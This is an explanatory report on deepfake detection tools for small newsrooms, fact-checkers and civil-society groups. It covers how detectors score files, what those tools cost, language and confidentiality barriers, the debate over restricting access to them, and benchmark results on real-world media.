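# Deepfake detection for small newsrooms, fact-checkers and civil-society groups: access, usability and shared tools

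## What detection tools do and who needs them

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show something real. Ordinary edits such as cropping or colour correction do not count. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, use the word only for media realistic enough to give a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. A deepfake detector is software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made or altered it. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups use detectors as one part of verification, which means checking whether media shows what it is claimed to show. Many detectors exist, but organisations without forensic staff often have trouble getting access to one or judging how reliable its results are.

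In late June 2025, a recording circulated in which a voice like that of John Waldron, an Oklahoma state legislator running to chair the state Democratic Party, disparaged Black leaders in Tulsa. Someone anonymously texted it to about 100 members, delegates and donors on the Friday afternoon before the party's convention, according to The Lost Ogle's *Robo Fail* (2025). The Black Wall Street Times (2025), a small Tulsa news outlet, ran the story under a headline that began "AUDIO LEAK". After readers objected, the outlet put the audio through several tools, concluded that it was fake and retracted the story before the party voted.

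The one tool the outlet named, Resemble.ai, found with high confidence that AI had generated the voice. Staff also examined three clips by ear and by waveform. Two had realistic pacing, faint breaths and shifts of emotion, which the outlet described as frequent signs of genuine speech, but it still judged them synthetic. Only the third was flat, with no audible breaths. Listening for the usual signs would therefore have misled staff on two of the three clips. Waldron told Boblitt (2025), in *New Oklahoma Democratic Party Chair Waldron discusses AI controversy and party plans*, that the audio was terrible and easy to challenge. He won the chair with 57% of the first-round vote.

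### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most current detectors are neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples rather than following hand-written rules. The developer collects genuine and AI-made files and labels each one. The network takes in each file as numbers. An image is represented by the colour values of its pixels, a video by a sequence of such images, and sound often by a spectrogram, which charts how much energy the recording has at each pitch over time. The network then outputs a single number, usually between 0 and 1.

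At the start of training, that number is arbitrary. A training procedure compares it with the label and adjusts the network's internal settings so that the next outputs are a little closer to 1 for AI-made files and to 0 for genuine ones. After a very large number of these corrections, the developer tests the network on labelled files that were not used in training, to check whether it has learned something general or only memorised its examples.

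Nobody tells the network what to look for, and it settles on whatever separates the two collections. Some of what separates them is real forensic evidence. Gazis and colleagues describe several kinds:

- Some image generators leave a statistical fingerprint of their own in the pixels.
- A video that transfers one person's expressions to another's face can look right in every single frame and still drift in geometry from one frame to the next.
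- The final blending and re-encoding of a fake can leave abnormal compression patterns, although the same step hides cruder traces.

But the difference a network learns between genuine and fake recordings can also come from how they were collected. If all the genuine recordings came from studios and all the fakes from cheap text-to-speech services, the network may learn to recognise studio sound, and will then do badly on a real voice recorded in a car.

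A detector's training history matters because a network trained on the output of older generators has no examples from newer ones. Gazis and colleagues call performance across different generators the central open challenge of the field. They also trace many failures in real use to treating "deepfake detection" as one uniform problem. For example, software designed to find swapped faces cannot detect a cloned voice.

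The network outputs a score, which many services show as a percentage. A score of 0.7 means that, by the network's own measure, the file looks more like the AI-made examples than the genuine ones. It can be read as "seven in ten such files are fake" only if someone has checked the scores against files of known origin and adjusted them to match.

Someone has to pick a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. A file that scores at or above the threshold counts as AI-made, and any other file counts as genuine. Often the developer has already picked the threshold and the user never sees it. Many reporters would like a yes-or-no answer. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a June 2026 workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists found a 70% confidence rating unhelpful. A threshold gives them a plain answer but hides how close the score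 was to the cutoff.

At any threshold, the detector can mark a genuine file as AI-made (a false alarm, or false positive) or an AI-made file as genuine (a missed fake, or false negative). The counts below are invented for illustration. They assume that a fact-checking team receives 1,000 files in a year, 100 of them AI-made, and can choose between two thresholds on the same detector.

| Threshold | Fakes caught | Missed fakes | Genuine files passed | False alarms |
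|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 882 | 18 |

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms from 90 to 18 but triples the missed fakes. As long as some genuine files score higher than some fakes, no threshold eliminates both errors. Which error does more harm depends on the story. If a fake is missed just before an election, voters may believe a candidate said something they never said. A false alarm can discredit both a genuine recording of an official and the person who took a risk to make it.

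The table also shows how little a single accuracy figure tells a buyer. At the 0.5 threshold the detector is right about 900 files in 1,000, so its maker could honestly advertise 90% accuracy. Yet it flags 180 files, and half of those are genuine. A program that called every file genuine would reach 90% as well. The Black Wall Street Times repeated Resemble's claim of an accuracy rate above 90%, which leaves open how often the tool raises a false alarm and on what sort of audio. (How detectors perform when outsiders measure them is a separate matter, and the answer varies a great deal with the file.)

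### Provenance data, watermarks and verification

A detector infers a file's origin from its content, while provenance data accompanies the file and records where it came from and how people edited it. The main open standard for this data is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA-enabled camera attaches a cryptographically secured record to each photo, and editing software that supports the standard updates the record or adds a new one. If the record survives, it can show which camera took a picture and what happened to it afterwards. Social media platforms regularly strip such data, as Schellmann and colleagues note, and one newsroom that adopted C2PA still loses the record when it publishes. Because records are often lost in these ways, a missing record is not evidence of forgery.

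Some AI generators hide a signal, called a watermark, in everything they make, and a matching detector can look for it. In November 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories used both content scoring and a watermark check on a viral picture of a supposed Homeland Security Investigations memo about Apple devices. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) reports that four online tools rated the picture very likely AI-generated. One of them, the watermark check SynthID, also showed that the image was "made or edited with OpenAI", which a content score cannot do. A watermark match is usually stronger evidence than a high content score, because a genuine photo is unlikely to contain the signal by chance. However, a match may also mean that somebody used an AI tool to retouch a real picture. If the detector finds no watermark, the file may come from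 a generator that does not add one.

Even a perfect answer about an item's origin would leave most of a journalist's question open. Schellmann and colleagues distinguish authentication, which confirms that an item is what it purports to be, from verification, which confirms the facts it is supposed to show. In their example, establishing that a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel is real takes one investigation, and reporters at The New York Times went to experts for a separate one to establish that the fragment came from an Iranian missile. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), a companion to the center's workshop report, therefore treats detectors as parts of a longer workflow and advises against using their results as the final decision on whether an item is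 "real" or "fake".

Two disputed recordings of American politicians show what each kind of evidence can establish. The first concerned Jeremy Moss, a Michigan state senator running for Congress, who said that a clip attributed to him was manipulated or invented. The Washington Post asked specialists to examine it, and *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* (Goodwin, 2026) reports their findings. Hany Farid, a leading expert in digital forensics, ran the clip through his company's detection model and saw no evidence of AI generation. He also heard no splices, and the file's metadata suggested that it was recorded on an iPhone. A second investigator used a commercial detector and also found no evidence of AI generation. But the clip remained unauthenticated because neither man could say who had recorded it, whether the voice was definitely Moss's, or what came before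 and after the excerpt.

Reporters at The Assembly in North Carolina investigated a 23-second clip that, according to the man who posted it, captured a former judge using a racial slur. They obtained an identical copy from someone else and interviewed the person who claimed to have recorded it. They asked for a longer version, which contained the same 23 seconds. The source also sent a video of a phone whose recording app showed the date as April 2016, when convincing voice cloning was not widely available. The reporters' account of these checks mentions no detector. The checks do not prove the clip is authentic. The date rests on a video from the same interested source, and the judge's attorneys maintain that someone doctored the clip and that he did not use the slur. Still, The Assembly could tell its readers where the recording was said to come from, which two forensic specialists could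 not do for the Michigan clip.

### The organisations concerned

The Assembly's method takes time and people. Schellmann and colleagues observe that authentication and verification require expertise, technical tools, databases and sometimes dedicated staff, which mostly only the largest and best-funded media organisations can afford. In big newsrooms, several editors, a designated fact-checker and a lawyer may also review a story before it is published. A small organisation, meaning here a newsroom, fact-checking team or civil-society group without its own forensic staff or a budget for specialist software, has few of these checks. The Tulsa outlet had no forensic expert like Hany Farid to call, and the three people with biographies under its retraction are its founder and editor-in-chief, its chief marketing officer and one other contributor.

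Fact-checking groups specialise in this work, but most are hardly better placed. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active projects worldwide on 1 June 2026. Its *2026 census* (2026) records 10 new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped posting. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries and found that 62% gained audience in 2025, while 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. More than a third cut staff that year, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab, which cites the same survey. So fewer people are checking files for more readers. A wrong call can also lead to a lawsuit, and Media Rights Agenda's *Poynter Institute Releases 2025 Fact-Checkers Report, Highlighting Crisis, Growth in Industry* notes that more of these organisations now face lawsuits.

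Deepfakes also personally threaten many of the people who check for them. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that deepfakes targeted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries between December 2023 and December 2025. RSF's *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* describes these cases as only the visible part of a much larger phenomenon. Women make up 74% of the cases, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary.

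Most commonly, fraudsters use a familiar face to sell supplements or financial services, and hundreds of fake items can target a single journalist at once, according to RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)*. Other fakes attribute false statements to journalists. In September 2025, a manipulated video appeared to show the Portuguese presenter Pedro Benevides accusing his government of conspiring with the pharmaceutical industry. Some fakes, including pornographic ones, aim only to humiliate. Activists face the same abuse. In a UN Women survey with 641 responses from 119 countries, 6% of the women human rights defenders, activists and media workers had been victims of deepfakes, according to Global Issues' *Abuse of women journalists made ‘easier and more damaging’ by AI* (2026).

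These figures count people under attack, not the doubtful files that reach small newsrooms. Some of those files are genuine recordings that somebody calls fake. Researchers call the advantage this gives to public figures the "liar's dividend". Goodwin reports that in August 2026 Representative Randy Fine of Florida suggested that surveillance footage of him "might have been an AI video", although his office had earlier confirmed that it showed him. A denial can also be true. On 4 December 2026 the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, declared that a clip imitating her voice was AI-generated. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) carried her statement and mentioned no test of the audio. A local editor who received that clip could print the denial at once, but would need evidence to say in the paper's own voice that the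 clip was fake.

Getting that evidence from a detector takes several steps, any of which can fail. The editor has to obtain a tool, have reason to trust it on this kind of file, read its result correctly, find time to run the check before the story is published, and then publish the finding where people who heard the clip will see it. The Tulsa outlet had access to a tool and published what it found, but it ran the check only after the story was out.

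## Getting access: price, restricted accounts, language and confidentiality

Commercial detectors range from free to more than $10,000 a year. Vendors usually count usage in scans or requests, each of which is one analysis of one file. The table gives list prices in US dollars from Reality Defender, Hive's *Pricing*, AI or Not's *AI Detection Pricing*, BitMind's *API Pricing* and Winston AI's *Flexible pricing for your needs*.

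| Vendor | Free allowance | A paid plan | What the plan buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 50 images a month, through code only | $399 a month | 1,000 scans of images, audio or video a month, for one user |
| Hive | At least $50 in credits, once the user adds a payment method | Pay as you go | More than ten models, including some that do other jobs |
| AI or Not | Free to start | $100 a month | Credits for 6,600 image checks or 13,300 seconds of video |
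| BitMind | 500 requests a month | $10 a month | 5,000 requests a month |
| Winston AI | 2,000 credits over 14 days | $18 a month, or $120 a year | 100,000 credits a month for checking text and images |

These figures are not always firm. BitMind's technical documentation lists 100 free requests a month instead of 500. Some vendors publish no price. Sensity AI negotiates each subscription separately, according to *5 AI-powered fact-checking tools for journalists* (Chukwu, 2025). Chukwu also lists a free option, the InVID-WeVerify browser extension, whose developers reserve some features for approved users.

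A small newsroom rarely needs 1,000 scans a month. If it checks ten files a month on the $399 plan, each check costs about $40. It may also go for months without a suspect file and then need an answer within the hour, so credits that roll over, like AI or Not's, suit it better than a monthly quota. Buyers who commit the most money get the lowest rates. On AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, an annual Reality Defender contract costs $10,800 upfront for up to 36,000 scans, or 30 cents a scan if the buyer uses them all.

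In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak of the human rights group WITNESS note that paid tools are not always reliable. They reviewed two years of suspected deepfakes that fact-checkers had sent to the group's forensic experts, and interviewed both fact-checkers and experts. A buyer would want to try a tool on familiar files before paying for it, which can be difficult. Essig's *Managing Your Plan & Billing*, an earlier help page for Reality Defender customers, ruled out both a free trial of the web app and refunds for cancelling mid-month.

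### What fact-checkers can afford

In the International Fact-Checking Network's latest survey, 14.2% of organisations had a 2025 budget of $20,000 or less, and another 22.7% had between $20,001 and $100,000. The annual Reality Defender contract would take more than half of a $20,000 budget, and the $399 monthly plan, at $4,788 a year, would take about a quarter. Nearly all of these organisations could afford BitMind at $10 a month, but a detector still has to compete with other software for funding. Meedan Check, a platform for handling tips that arrive through messaging apps, costs $400 a month plus a $150 activation fee, according to Chukwu.

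Income has also become harder to predict. In the same survey, 45.3% of organisations reported lower revenue in 2025. Meta, which pays outside fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms, ended that programme in the United States. Meta's payments made up 34.3% of the average organisation's revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% a year earlier, while TikTok's share dropped from 11.9% to 5.1%. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, cut media spending in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after it lost its Meta and TikTok income, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab.

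More losses may follow. In April 2026 Meta's fact-checking programme still operated in 124 countries (RMIT, *The Repost*, 2026). By September the company was testing Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections, in Latin America, and had suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end (Bell, 2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). Among the 85 organisations that told the International Fact-Checking Network how much they relied on Meta, 37.7% drew more than half of their revenue from the company. Any 12-month contract would be a risk for an organisation in that position.

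It is less clear how often price keeps fact-checkers from using a detector. High cost was a barrier to using AI for 48.9% of organisations in the survey, but the question covered AI tools in general, and the most common uses were research and translation. Access to technology or tools was among the biggest challenges for 30.7%, down from 44.3% the year before. The International Fact-Checking Network cautions that the drop may reflect real progress, or may only mean that worries about money displaced other concerns.

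### Free tools that start to charge

A company can withdraw a free allowance after people have come to depend on it. When Reality Defender opened its detector to outside developers, its chief executive wrote that protection shouldn't be only for those with enterprise budgets, and he named journalists among the intended users. The free plan then covered 50 scans a month of images or audio, according to Reality Defender's *Deploy Deepfake Detection With Just Two Lines of Code*. On 5 November 2026 the company limited it to images. Anyone with a suspect recording now has to pay or ask the sales team for a trial, according to the notice at the top of Colman's *Reality Defender Launches Free Access to Deepfake Detection API*. The Tulsa outlet's clip was audio, so today's free plan would not have covered it.

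The paid plans changed too. According to Essig, $399 used to buy 250 scans a month in the web app and accounts for three people. It now buys 1,000 scans but only one account, which is worse for a three-person newsroom that checks a few dozen files a month.

Researchers told anlen and Wojciak that services across the market start out free or cheap and raise their prices once they have many users. anlen and Wojciak consider this especially harmful to journalists and human rights groups that have built a tool into their routine. Vendors do have a reason, since every scan uses their computing time.

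### Checks that readers can repeat

Some fact-checkers avoid paid tools even when they have the money. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. Cost was a key factor for four of them, in Poland, Nigeria and India. The Nigerian, an investigative journalist, said his organisation could not afford premium features and kept to free, open-source tools. But he was talking about software that picks out checkable claims during live debates, not about deepfake detectors.

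Three of the four also preferred open tools because readers can use them too. A Polish fact-checker said that her organisation used no paid AI recognition tools because "we want to give a chance to our readers to check our facts". Reader access is a harder condition to meet than a low price, because a grant can buy a subscription for a newsroom but not for everyone who reads the article. If a free tool later starts to charge, readers who follow the link in an old fact-check can no longer run the test themselves.

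Interviewees used detectors, including Hive's, and five described running the same file through several tools or looking for a better copy. But four did not understand how the tools arrived at their confidence scores, and seven wanted to know where an automated tool came from and what data its developers had trained it on, so they could judge when to rely on it. The Polish fact-checker found it ironic to teach readers not to trust things on the internet and then ask them to trust a program that nobody could explain. Ten interviews, all in English, cannot show how common these views are, but they show why a cheaper subscription would not satisfy everyone.

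### Programming, connections and language

Reality Defender's free plan works only through an API, which lets one program use another. The company advertises that this takes two lines of code, but a reporter who has never programmed would first have to install a programming language and set up an access token. According to Reality Defender's introduction to the service, users of the free plan also could not submit a link to a social media post, so they had to download the file first. The browser version, which most reporters could use right away, starts at $399.

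One fact-checker told anlen and Wojciak of WITNESS that people like them couldn't use a voice tool because it required Python, a programming language. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 35% of organisations named a lack of technical expertise as a barrier to using AI. Slow or unstable internet connections are another obstacle, since most web services can't start until the whole file is uploaded. To avoid this, anlen and Wojciak recommend tools that work offline, although heavy storage and processing demands can exclude the same users.

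Language limits access even for those who can pay. The Duke Reporters' Lab counts fact-checking projects in 70 languages, but Reality Defender lists only eight for its audio detection: English, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, German, French, Russian and Mandarin. Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili are not on the list. The software may still return a score for a recording in one of these languages, but the user has little reason to rely on it. Even experts working with WITNESS struggled to verify a recorded conversation from Sudan because their tool could not process the local language.

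Another kind of detector compares a suspect voice or face with genuine samples of the same person. It works best for famous people. When the experts received a case about a local journalist in Venezuela, there was too little public material of the journalist to make the comparison.

Five of the ten people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said that many automated tools were less reliable outside English or with non-Western accents. The Nigerian journalist said that most AI tools could not understand him, but an Argentine fact-checker praised a transcription tool made by Argentinians. Two interviewees saw a small advantage in the neglect of their languages, because AI fakes in them were noticeably worse and so easier to spot. They said this in mid-2024, however, and generators have improved a great deal since then.

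### Uploading a source's file

To use a web-based detector, a newsroom has to upload the file to a server it does not control. This hardly matters for a clip that thousands of people have already shared. It is riskier for a recording that one source gave to one reporter, because the voice, background noise or metadata may identify the person who made it. Somebody could break into the server, or a court could order the company to hand over the file.

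Vendors do not always explain what happens to uploads. According to anlen and Wojciak, unclear rules on how long a company keeps files, where it stores them and how it disposes of them may deter people from uploading sensitive material. Essig's help page did explain that a customer could email the company to have an account and its data permanently deleted. The company would do so within 30 days of verifying the request, which is a long time if a source is in danger now.

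A reporter can remove identifying passages before uploading a file, but editing it can change the result. WITNESS describes a detector that correctly labelled an AI-generated image as fake, then labelled it authentic after somebody cropped it or lowered its resolution. Running the detector on the newsroom's own computers is safer because the file is never uploaded. BitMind offers this in its enterprise plan, which it prices individually for each customer. Open-source models are free to download but require someone who can program. The organisations that most need to protect a source may therefore have the most difficulty using a detector safely.

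### Should the best detectors be open to everyone?

The obstacles so far are mostly side effects of how companies build and sell software. But some researchers would restrict access on purpose, because people who make fakes can use detectors too. In *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) use "detection access" to mean who may use a tool and on what terms, and "detection utility" to mean how well it works. They point out that increasing access can reduce utility.

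Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, explain how this happens. They rank five levels of exposure, from the most open to the most closed:

- Developers publish the trained detector. Anyone can run it, and a maker of fakes can train a generator against it until the output passes.
- Developers keep the detector on their own server but let anyone submit an almost unlimited number of files.
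- Developers publish the design without the trained settings. Only people with the skill, data and computing power to train it can use it.
- Developers run a controlled service, which approves each user and can cap the number of files.
- One organisation keeps the detector to itself and doesn't reveal that it exists.

Unlimited submissions are dangerous because an attacker can keep altering a fake until the detector misses it. Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of fakes, and someone submits one fake repeatedly, each time with changes too small for a viewer to notice. If every version has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through, the attacker will need 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of at least one success is about 5% after 50 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

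A cap on submissions therefore slows attackers down. At 50 images a month, the limit on Reality Defender's free plan, 1,000 attempts would take 20 months. But anyone with a credit card can buy 1,000 scans a month for $399, or 5,000 requests from BitMind for $10. A fraud ring or a political campaign could easily afford either, while $399 a month is a serious expense for a fact-checker who lives on $20,000 a year. Price is a poor way to keep attackers out, so there is a case for checking who users are instead.

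Leibowicz and colleagues recommend "goldilocks exposure", a middle course with several levels of access to detectors. They argue that if developers share too little, fewer people will work on detection and most defenders will miss the latest advances. A small number of trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors. Civil-society hubs would get weaker versions, with monitoring and limits on use, and would vet journalists and activists in their own networks. The hubs would have reasons to admit as many people as possible, but could lose access if they vetted carelessly. Users would also receive training and funding, and a file that could do great harm would be sent on for checking with better detectors.

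The proposal is based on reasoning and on workshops with ten specialists, not on a trial. The three specialists with newsroom expertise all worked for global media organisations. The paper also does not measure how much longer a detector stays useful when its developers restrict access to it. Some of its evidence suggests that deliberate evasion is only part of the problem. In a 2020 competition that Facebook funded, the best entry reached only about 65% accuracy on videos from real users. Those users had not made the videos to fool detectors, so keeping the detectors secret would not have improved the result.

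WITNESS (2021) called for funders, journalism educators and social media platforms to build detection skills among journalists and rights defenders worldwide, and for a standing group of forensic experts they could consult. WITNESS (2023) recommended that detection tools be accessible to those who need them most. In anlen (2024), the group describes a "detection equity gap" between the tools' technical capabilities and their practical value. The gap is widest in the Global Majority, WITNESS's term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas. WITNESS's executive director, Sam Gregory, repeated in *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* that the tools "are not in the hands of those who need them most".

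The two sides are closer than they may seem. Gregory wrote the 2021 article on detection access with Stray, Ovadya and Leibowicz, and anlen and Wojciak accept that attackers can exploit detailed knowledge of a detector, so they ask developers to explain in general terms what a tool can do, not to publish its code. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it is worse for detectors to be out of reach for many people or for attackers to learn how to evade them. Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions could leave people in poorer countries with little access if nobody pays for the hubs. They say some would still prefer this to detectors that are useless everywhere, but they argue for aiming at equity.

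Who gets access to a restricted detector depends largely on who vets the applicants. The BBC, whose BBC Verify team has roughly 60 reporters according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*, would be an obvious candidate for any list of trusted users. Established fact-checkers might qualify through their networks, since 77.4% of those in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey belong to a regional network. A local newsroom that gets one suspicious recording a year has little reason to apply in advance, and it would not have time to apply once the recording arrived. Even if an approved newsroom published a restricted detector's result, its readers could not repeat the check, and the fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study valued checks that readers can repeat.

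## How well detectors work on the files small organisations receive

A newsroom with a detector still has to find out whether it works on the files people send in. Detectors do best on clean, simple material. One example, from anlen and Wojciak, is a fake video of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, who speaks straight to the camera with clear sound and no background noise. But most of what fact-checkers receive has lost quality passing through messaging apps and social platforms, and some of it is in a language or format missing from the detector's training data.

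### What sharing does to a file

When someone posts a video or sends it through a messaging app, the service usually re-encodes it to save space. Compression discards fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, and a lower resolution blends neighbouring pixels. The statistical traces that AI generators leave are also fine detail, so they can disappear while the picture looks much the same to a person. Re-encoding also adds marks that a detector may mistake for manipulation in a genuine file. Each move to another platform can repeat these effects. *LITE* (2026), a paper on image detection, cites recent studies in which detectors performed markedly worse after social-media compression.

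Some files are recordings of other recordings. In June 2025, WITNESS's forensic experts received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran that somebody had filmed from a monitor playing CCTV footage. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) also describes leaked audio of an alleged WhatsApp conversation involving Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia. The experts had only a recording of that audio playing on another device. Copies like these lack the original's metadata and much of the detail that detectors need.

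Harmless edits can also cause detection errors. In Georgia, a video used as evidence in a legal case against protesters was flagged as AI because of blurred areas and a red circle around a key detail. Experts had to explain that these were ordinary editing effects.

Other sounds can make a voice harder to analyse. Loud music masked important traces in a recording attributed to the president of Georgia, and overlapping voices hampered the analysis of a supposed phone call between an Indian politician and a YouTube influencer. If a recording mixes genuine and cloned voices, a detector may also misjudge the whole file.

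Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, measured some of these effects on audio that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. They used open-source detectors retrained on part of the same collection. Average accuracy was about 8% lower on clips with background noise and 18% lower on clips with music. Music also made the detectors miss many more fakes.

Further processing may affect detectors less once a file has circulated. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) blurred, compressed and rotated political images and videos from social media, and changed their colours and brightness. This made little difference to most of the academic and government detectors they tested. They suggest this is because the files had already been heavily processed.

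### Languages, faces and scenes missing from the training data

In Sudan, a leaked walkie-talkie transmission allegedly captured military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. Radio conversations often occupy different frequencies from the recordings used to train detectors. The detection models could not reach a conclusion, and the analysts reported low confidence. In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, anlen (2025) considers that better than a bad answer, but adds that a tool that fails without explanation confuses its users.

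Some tools could not process a leaked Cambodian recording because they did not support Khmer. In other cases, experts said that a lack of training data in Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic limited the tools' accuracy. A vendor's claim to support Spanish or Arabic therefore does not guarantee that its tool will be accurate on a particular dialect.

Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy was about 7% lower on non-English audio than on English. That is an average over some 40 languages, so the gap for any one of them could be much larger. Wojciak and anlen see a move towards detectors that work equally well in every language. Even with such detectors, reviewers need to know the language. WITNESS's experts sometimes did not, so they had to rely on the software's result and had no way to spot a mistake.

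The evidence on skin tone is thinner. Detectors returned uncertain results on a video of a Ghanaian political figure, and experts blamed a combination of heavy compression and his darker skin, but one case cannot separate the two causes. Skin tone could plausibly matter because popular training collections consist largely of white faces, and anlen and Wojciak report that detectors were more likely to label the faces of people who are not white as fake. Chandra and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of skin colour in their images. However, the image detectors they examined performed so badly overall that this might have hidden a real difference, so newsrooms cannot assume from this result that detectors work equally well across skin tones.

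Many detectors examine only faces, so they are useless for footage of explosions, fires or military operations at night. Incode, a commercial tool for checking identities, rejects a picture if it finds no face or only a very small one.

### What recent tests found

Researchers often report AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, or 100%, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUC and still give many wrong verdicts if its threshold is badly chosen.

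Deepfake-Eval-2024 showed early on that detectors performed worse on files circulating online than in laboratory tests. Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site. The AUC of open-source detectors was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the older datasets developers had tested them on. The best commercial products, in their December 2024 versions, correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio.

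The audio figure probably overstates how well the detectors work. When no outside source could settle whether a recording was genuine, the researchers labelled it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Some of the labels used to score the detectors therefore depended on the results of similar products.

These results are for software that is now two years old, but detectors still struggle with generators newer than their training data. In *DF26* (2026), a test from September, two leading video detectors had AUCs of 94.3% and 92.3% on an established collection of fakes. On videos from newer generators, their AUCs fell to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing, and 63.1%. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), which draws on more than 50,000 video clips, also reports near-perfect results on an older laboratory dataset and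 a steep drop on deepfakes from TikTok, YouTube and other platforms.

Those two tests mainly covered research software. Companies update their products more often, and some of these products do much better, at least on images. In September 2025 Lin and colleagues tried commercial tools on mostly American political images from social media. Reality Defender classified 93.5% of them correctly, AI or Not 89%, Hive 84% and Winston AI 62%. However, 200 of the 232 images were fake, so a program that labelled every image fake would have scored 86%.

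On 173 political videos, all three commercial tools did worse than a program that called every video fake. The published percentages imply that Hive missed 93 of the 141 fakes and wrongly flagged three of the 32 genuine videos. (The paper's text describes Hive's main error as calling real videos fake, but the percentages fit only if it mostly missed fakes.) AI or Not missed 24 fakes but flagged 19 of the genuine videos, so a newsroom using it would have had reason to doubt most of its genuine footage.

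Small images are harder still. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 79 fake and 21 genuine images chosen to be difficult. Of the 100 images, 78 were about thumbnail size, at most 256 pixels on the longer side. Neural Defend, a commercial service, caught 99% of the fakes and passed 86% of the genuine images. For Reality Defender, the figures were 84% and 90%. Hive passed every genuine image but caught only 30% of the fakes, although it had caught more than 80% of the fake political images in Lin and colleagues' test.

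Hive's AUC on the small images was still 0.90, so it usually gave fakes higher scores than genuine pictures. But most of the fakes' scores fell below the 0.5 threshold the researchers used. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes, but a fact-checker with one doubtful picture can't know where to set it. Most of the 24 open-source detectors did worse than the commercial services, and several general-purpose chatbots ranked between the two groups.

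Detectors can also mistake clear, professional photographs for AI-generated images. In April and May 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran 15 authentic photos of the war between the United States and Iran through five detectors. The detectors wrongly labelled the photos AI-generated in ten of 75 checks (13.33%). ScamAI, which is marketed as having industry-leading accuracy, made six of the ten errors.

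The results for audio conflict. Thompson's *Do tools that claim to detect AI fakes work?* (2026) reported on more than 1,000 tests of AI detectors. The Star's reprint of the same New York Times investigation, *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), says the tools were better at detecting fake audio. Sensity and Resemble.ai (the tool the Tulsa outlet used) did best. But Wojciak and anlen call audio the most challenging kind of AI manipulation, possibly because they work mostly with leaked calls and voice messages, which are often noisy and compressed.

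### Six free tools and a human investigator

A small organisation may have to rely on free tools. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared six free, publicly available image tools. Two investigators with law-enforcement experience ran the tests.

Three of the tools, Forensically, FotoForensics and the InVID-WeVerify browser extension, produce maps of features such as compression and noise, which an expert has to interpret because the tools give no verdict. An investigator used each tool on 100 images, 63 fake and 37 genuine, and decided from the maps whether each image was fake. The fakes included ordinary photo manipulation as well as AI-made pictures.

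The other three, FaceOnLive, BitMind and DecopyAI, are AI classifiers that return a verdict and a score. They received a different set of 150 images, 90 fake and 60 genuine. Before seeing any results, one investigator judged the same 150 images by eye, using only the zoom function.

| Method | Images | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Genuine images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 100 | 78% | 83% | 70% |
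| FotoForensics | 100 | 74% | 84% | 57% |
| InVID-WeVerify | 100 | 69% | 87% | 38% |
| FaceOnLive | 150 | 79% | 70% | 92% |
| BitMind | 150 | 68% | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI | 150 | 66% | 48% | 93% |
| Investigator, by eye | 150 | 94% | 94% | 93% |

The forensic tools led the investigators to judge too many genuine images to be fake. With InVID-WeVerify, they misjudged well over half of the genuine images, partly because resizing and recompression leave traces that look like tampering. The classifiers rarely labelled a genuine image as fake, but BitMind and DecopyAI missed about half of the fakes. All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars.

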